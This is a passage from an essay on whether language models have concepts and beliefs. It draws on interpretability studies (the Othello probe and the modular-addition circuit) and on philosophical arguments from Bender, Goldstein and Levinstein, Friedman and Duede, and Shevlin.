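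The experiment shows that the feature affects what the model writes. Since one feature contributes to many different outputs about the same bridge, it also resembles the common basis that Evans looked for behind thoughts that share a component.

In another study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the rules or a board. It learned to continue games with legal moves, even when they left out of its training all games with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity what was on each of the 64 squares. The probe's error rate was as low as 1.7 per cent. When they altered the internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. The model evidently contained a record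 of the position and used it to choose moves.

The most detailed example is arithmetic on a loop of 113 numbers, where counting returns to 0 after 112. On this loop, 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small model on some of these sums. At first it memorised them, so it did perfectly on those sums and poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

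Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The model had come to treat each number as an angle on a circle with 113 steps. It uses several speeds of rotation, and at speed *k* each step is an angle of *w* = 2π*k*/113. To add *a* and *b*, it combines their sines and cosines using the rule

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

and the corresponding rule for sines. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). The right answer scores 1 because turning back by *c* leads to the starting point, give or take whole turns.

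A single speed doesn't separate the candidates well. The model combined five speeds, and the table shows the scores for 55 + 71 at three speeds chosen for illustration.

| Candidate answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 2.435 |
| 69 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.848 |

At the slowest speed, 14 scores almost as high as 13. A faster rotation separates neighbouring numbers but may give a high score to a distant one, such as 69 at *k* = 2. Only the right answer gets the top score at every speed.

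Early in training, this model was much like Block's machine, with a stored answer for each sum. Later it was more like Evans's speaker who has learned the words of a language, because it used one procedure for both old and new sums. Since it did only modular addition, we would hardly say it had the concept of a number. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers have found related methods for ordinary addition in large models, but think that models combine such methods with shortcuts. In the last few moves of a game, for example, the Othello model seemed to rely less on its record of the board.

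### Why the inside isn't enough

Goldstein and Levinstein expect it to be easier to establish whether models have beliefs if beliefs are inner representations, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026) reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that findings about a model's internals are too fragile unless researchers have a wide range of behaviour to help interpret them.

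One problem is that the results depend on which concepts researchers look for. In the Othello model, simple probes failed when researchers used them to look for black and white discs, but worked when Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Attempts to find a representation of truth have had similar trouble. An early probe learned to separate true sentences from false ones, but failed on sentences containing a negation. Later researchers had more success with larger models. But even a probe that sorts every test sentence correctly may have found a representation of what experts generally believe rather than of what is true, if the two match in all those sentences.

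Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A builder who isn't sure whether a beam is sound may treat it as weak and prop it up, just as she would if she believed it was weak. To find out whether she believes it or merely accepts it, we would have to see what she does when less is at stake or when she gets new evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can detect such distinctions in a model, and they compare the attempt to studying a single ostrich feather in the hope of discovering flight. They would rather begin with how models' behaviour changes as researchers vary the kind of request, the tools available, the earlier conversation and the training.

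Their criticism applies more to beliefs, desires and intentions than to concepts. The builder has the concept BEAM whether she believes or only accepts that the beam is weak. The criticism also matters less for the best internal studies, which already include behaviour. Li and colleagues, for example, changed the record of a disc and checked which moves the model then made. But these studies still cover a narrow range of situations. To find out whether the bridge feature underlies a concept, researchers could switch it off and ask about the Golden Gate Bridge's colour, location and history, then ask the same questions about Brooklyn Bridge. If the model failed all the questions about the Golden Gate Bridge but still answered those about Brooklyn Bridge, we would have much better evidence than we get from making it claim to be a bridge.

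Bilgrami's point about Peter's inner symbols applies to features too. We need to look at behaviour to work out what a feature might be the basis of, and we can then use an internal experiment to test whether there is such a basis.

### Whether a model's history rules out understanding

Some critics think a model's words mean nothing to it because of how it learned them, regardless of what it can do or what is inside it. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that the text a model produces isn't grounded in any intention to communicate, because the model's training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

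Bender and Alexander Koller had earlier described an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can pass for an islander. They argued that if an islander invented a catapult and wrote about it, the octopus wouldn't know what the message was about, because it has only encountered messages.

Grzankowski and colleagues object that nobody has shown models lack any grasp of what people intend. Predicting what someone will write next may be easier for a system that represents what the writer is trying to do, and such representations are also useful when the system is later trained on people's ratings. They also reject the argument that a model is "just" predicting the next word. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to solve a small problem in logic, whether or not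 we call that prediction. The description "it predicts the next word" fits every possible output equally well, so we can't use it to work out which tasks a model will manage.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer the claim that models have no contact with the world. Cats caused people to write about cats, and that writing shaped the models, so a causal chain connects cats to whatever in a model corresponds to them. They are undecided about the octopus, which might be able to work out what a catapult is like from what people write about it, much as scientists work out what things too small to see are like. Many current models also process images, so the objection no longer applies to them in its original form.

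This indirect connection resembles the one in Putnam's elm example. But Putnam's speaker intends to defer to experts, and whether models have intentions is part of the dispute. A model that accepts a correction and then applies it to new cases behaves as Burge's patient did. That is some evidence of deference, though a habit of agreeing with users could also explain why the model accepts the correction.

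Models often describe their own feelings, but their training gives us good reason to discount this behaviour. Shevlin observes that we would expect it of any system trained on human writing, whether or not the system felt anything. Shevlin also distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which apply only if the right mechanism is present, from "shallow" ones, which don't depend much on the mechanism. Nausea is deep, because the word doesn't cover just any unpleasant sensation. Mental imagery is deep too. Some people who report having none can still do tasks that most of us do by picturing an object as it turns, and we say that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind. Belief and desire may be shallow enough for models to have them.

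In *Deflating Deflationism*, Shevlin and his colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism, which allows us to credit models with states like belief and knowledge but urges more caution about consciousness. They treat people's readiness to describe models this way as evidence that models have such states, though further facts could outweigh it. Critics could object that this makes the claim true by weakening the word "belief". They answer that some real mental states are simpler than ordinary human beliefs, such as an inner state that has content and plays the right part in causing behaviour, but lacks the emotions that accompany many of our beliefs. This answers the objection only if such states explain what a model does in a range of situations, as the board record does in the Othello model.

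Shevlin also suggests treating belief as something a system can have to different degrees and in several respects. If we treated concepts the same way, we could say that a model is better than the chemist's neighbour at working out what follows from water being H2O, but worse at noticing that the glass is about to overflow. Burge would probably answer that this compares how well they grasp the concept WATER, and that we still have to decide whether the model has it at all.
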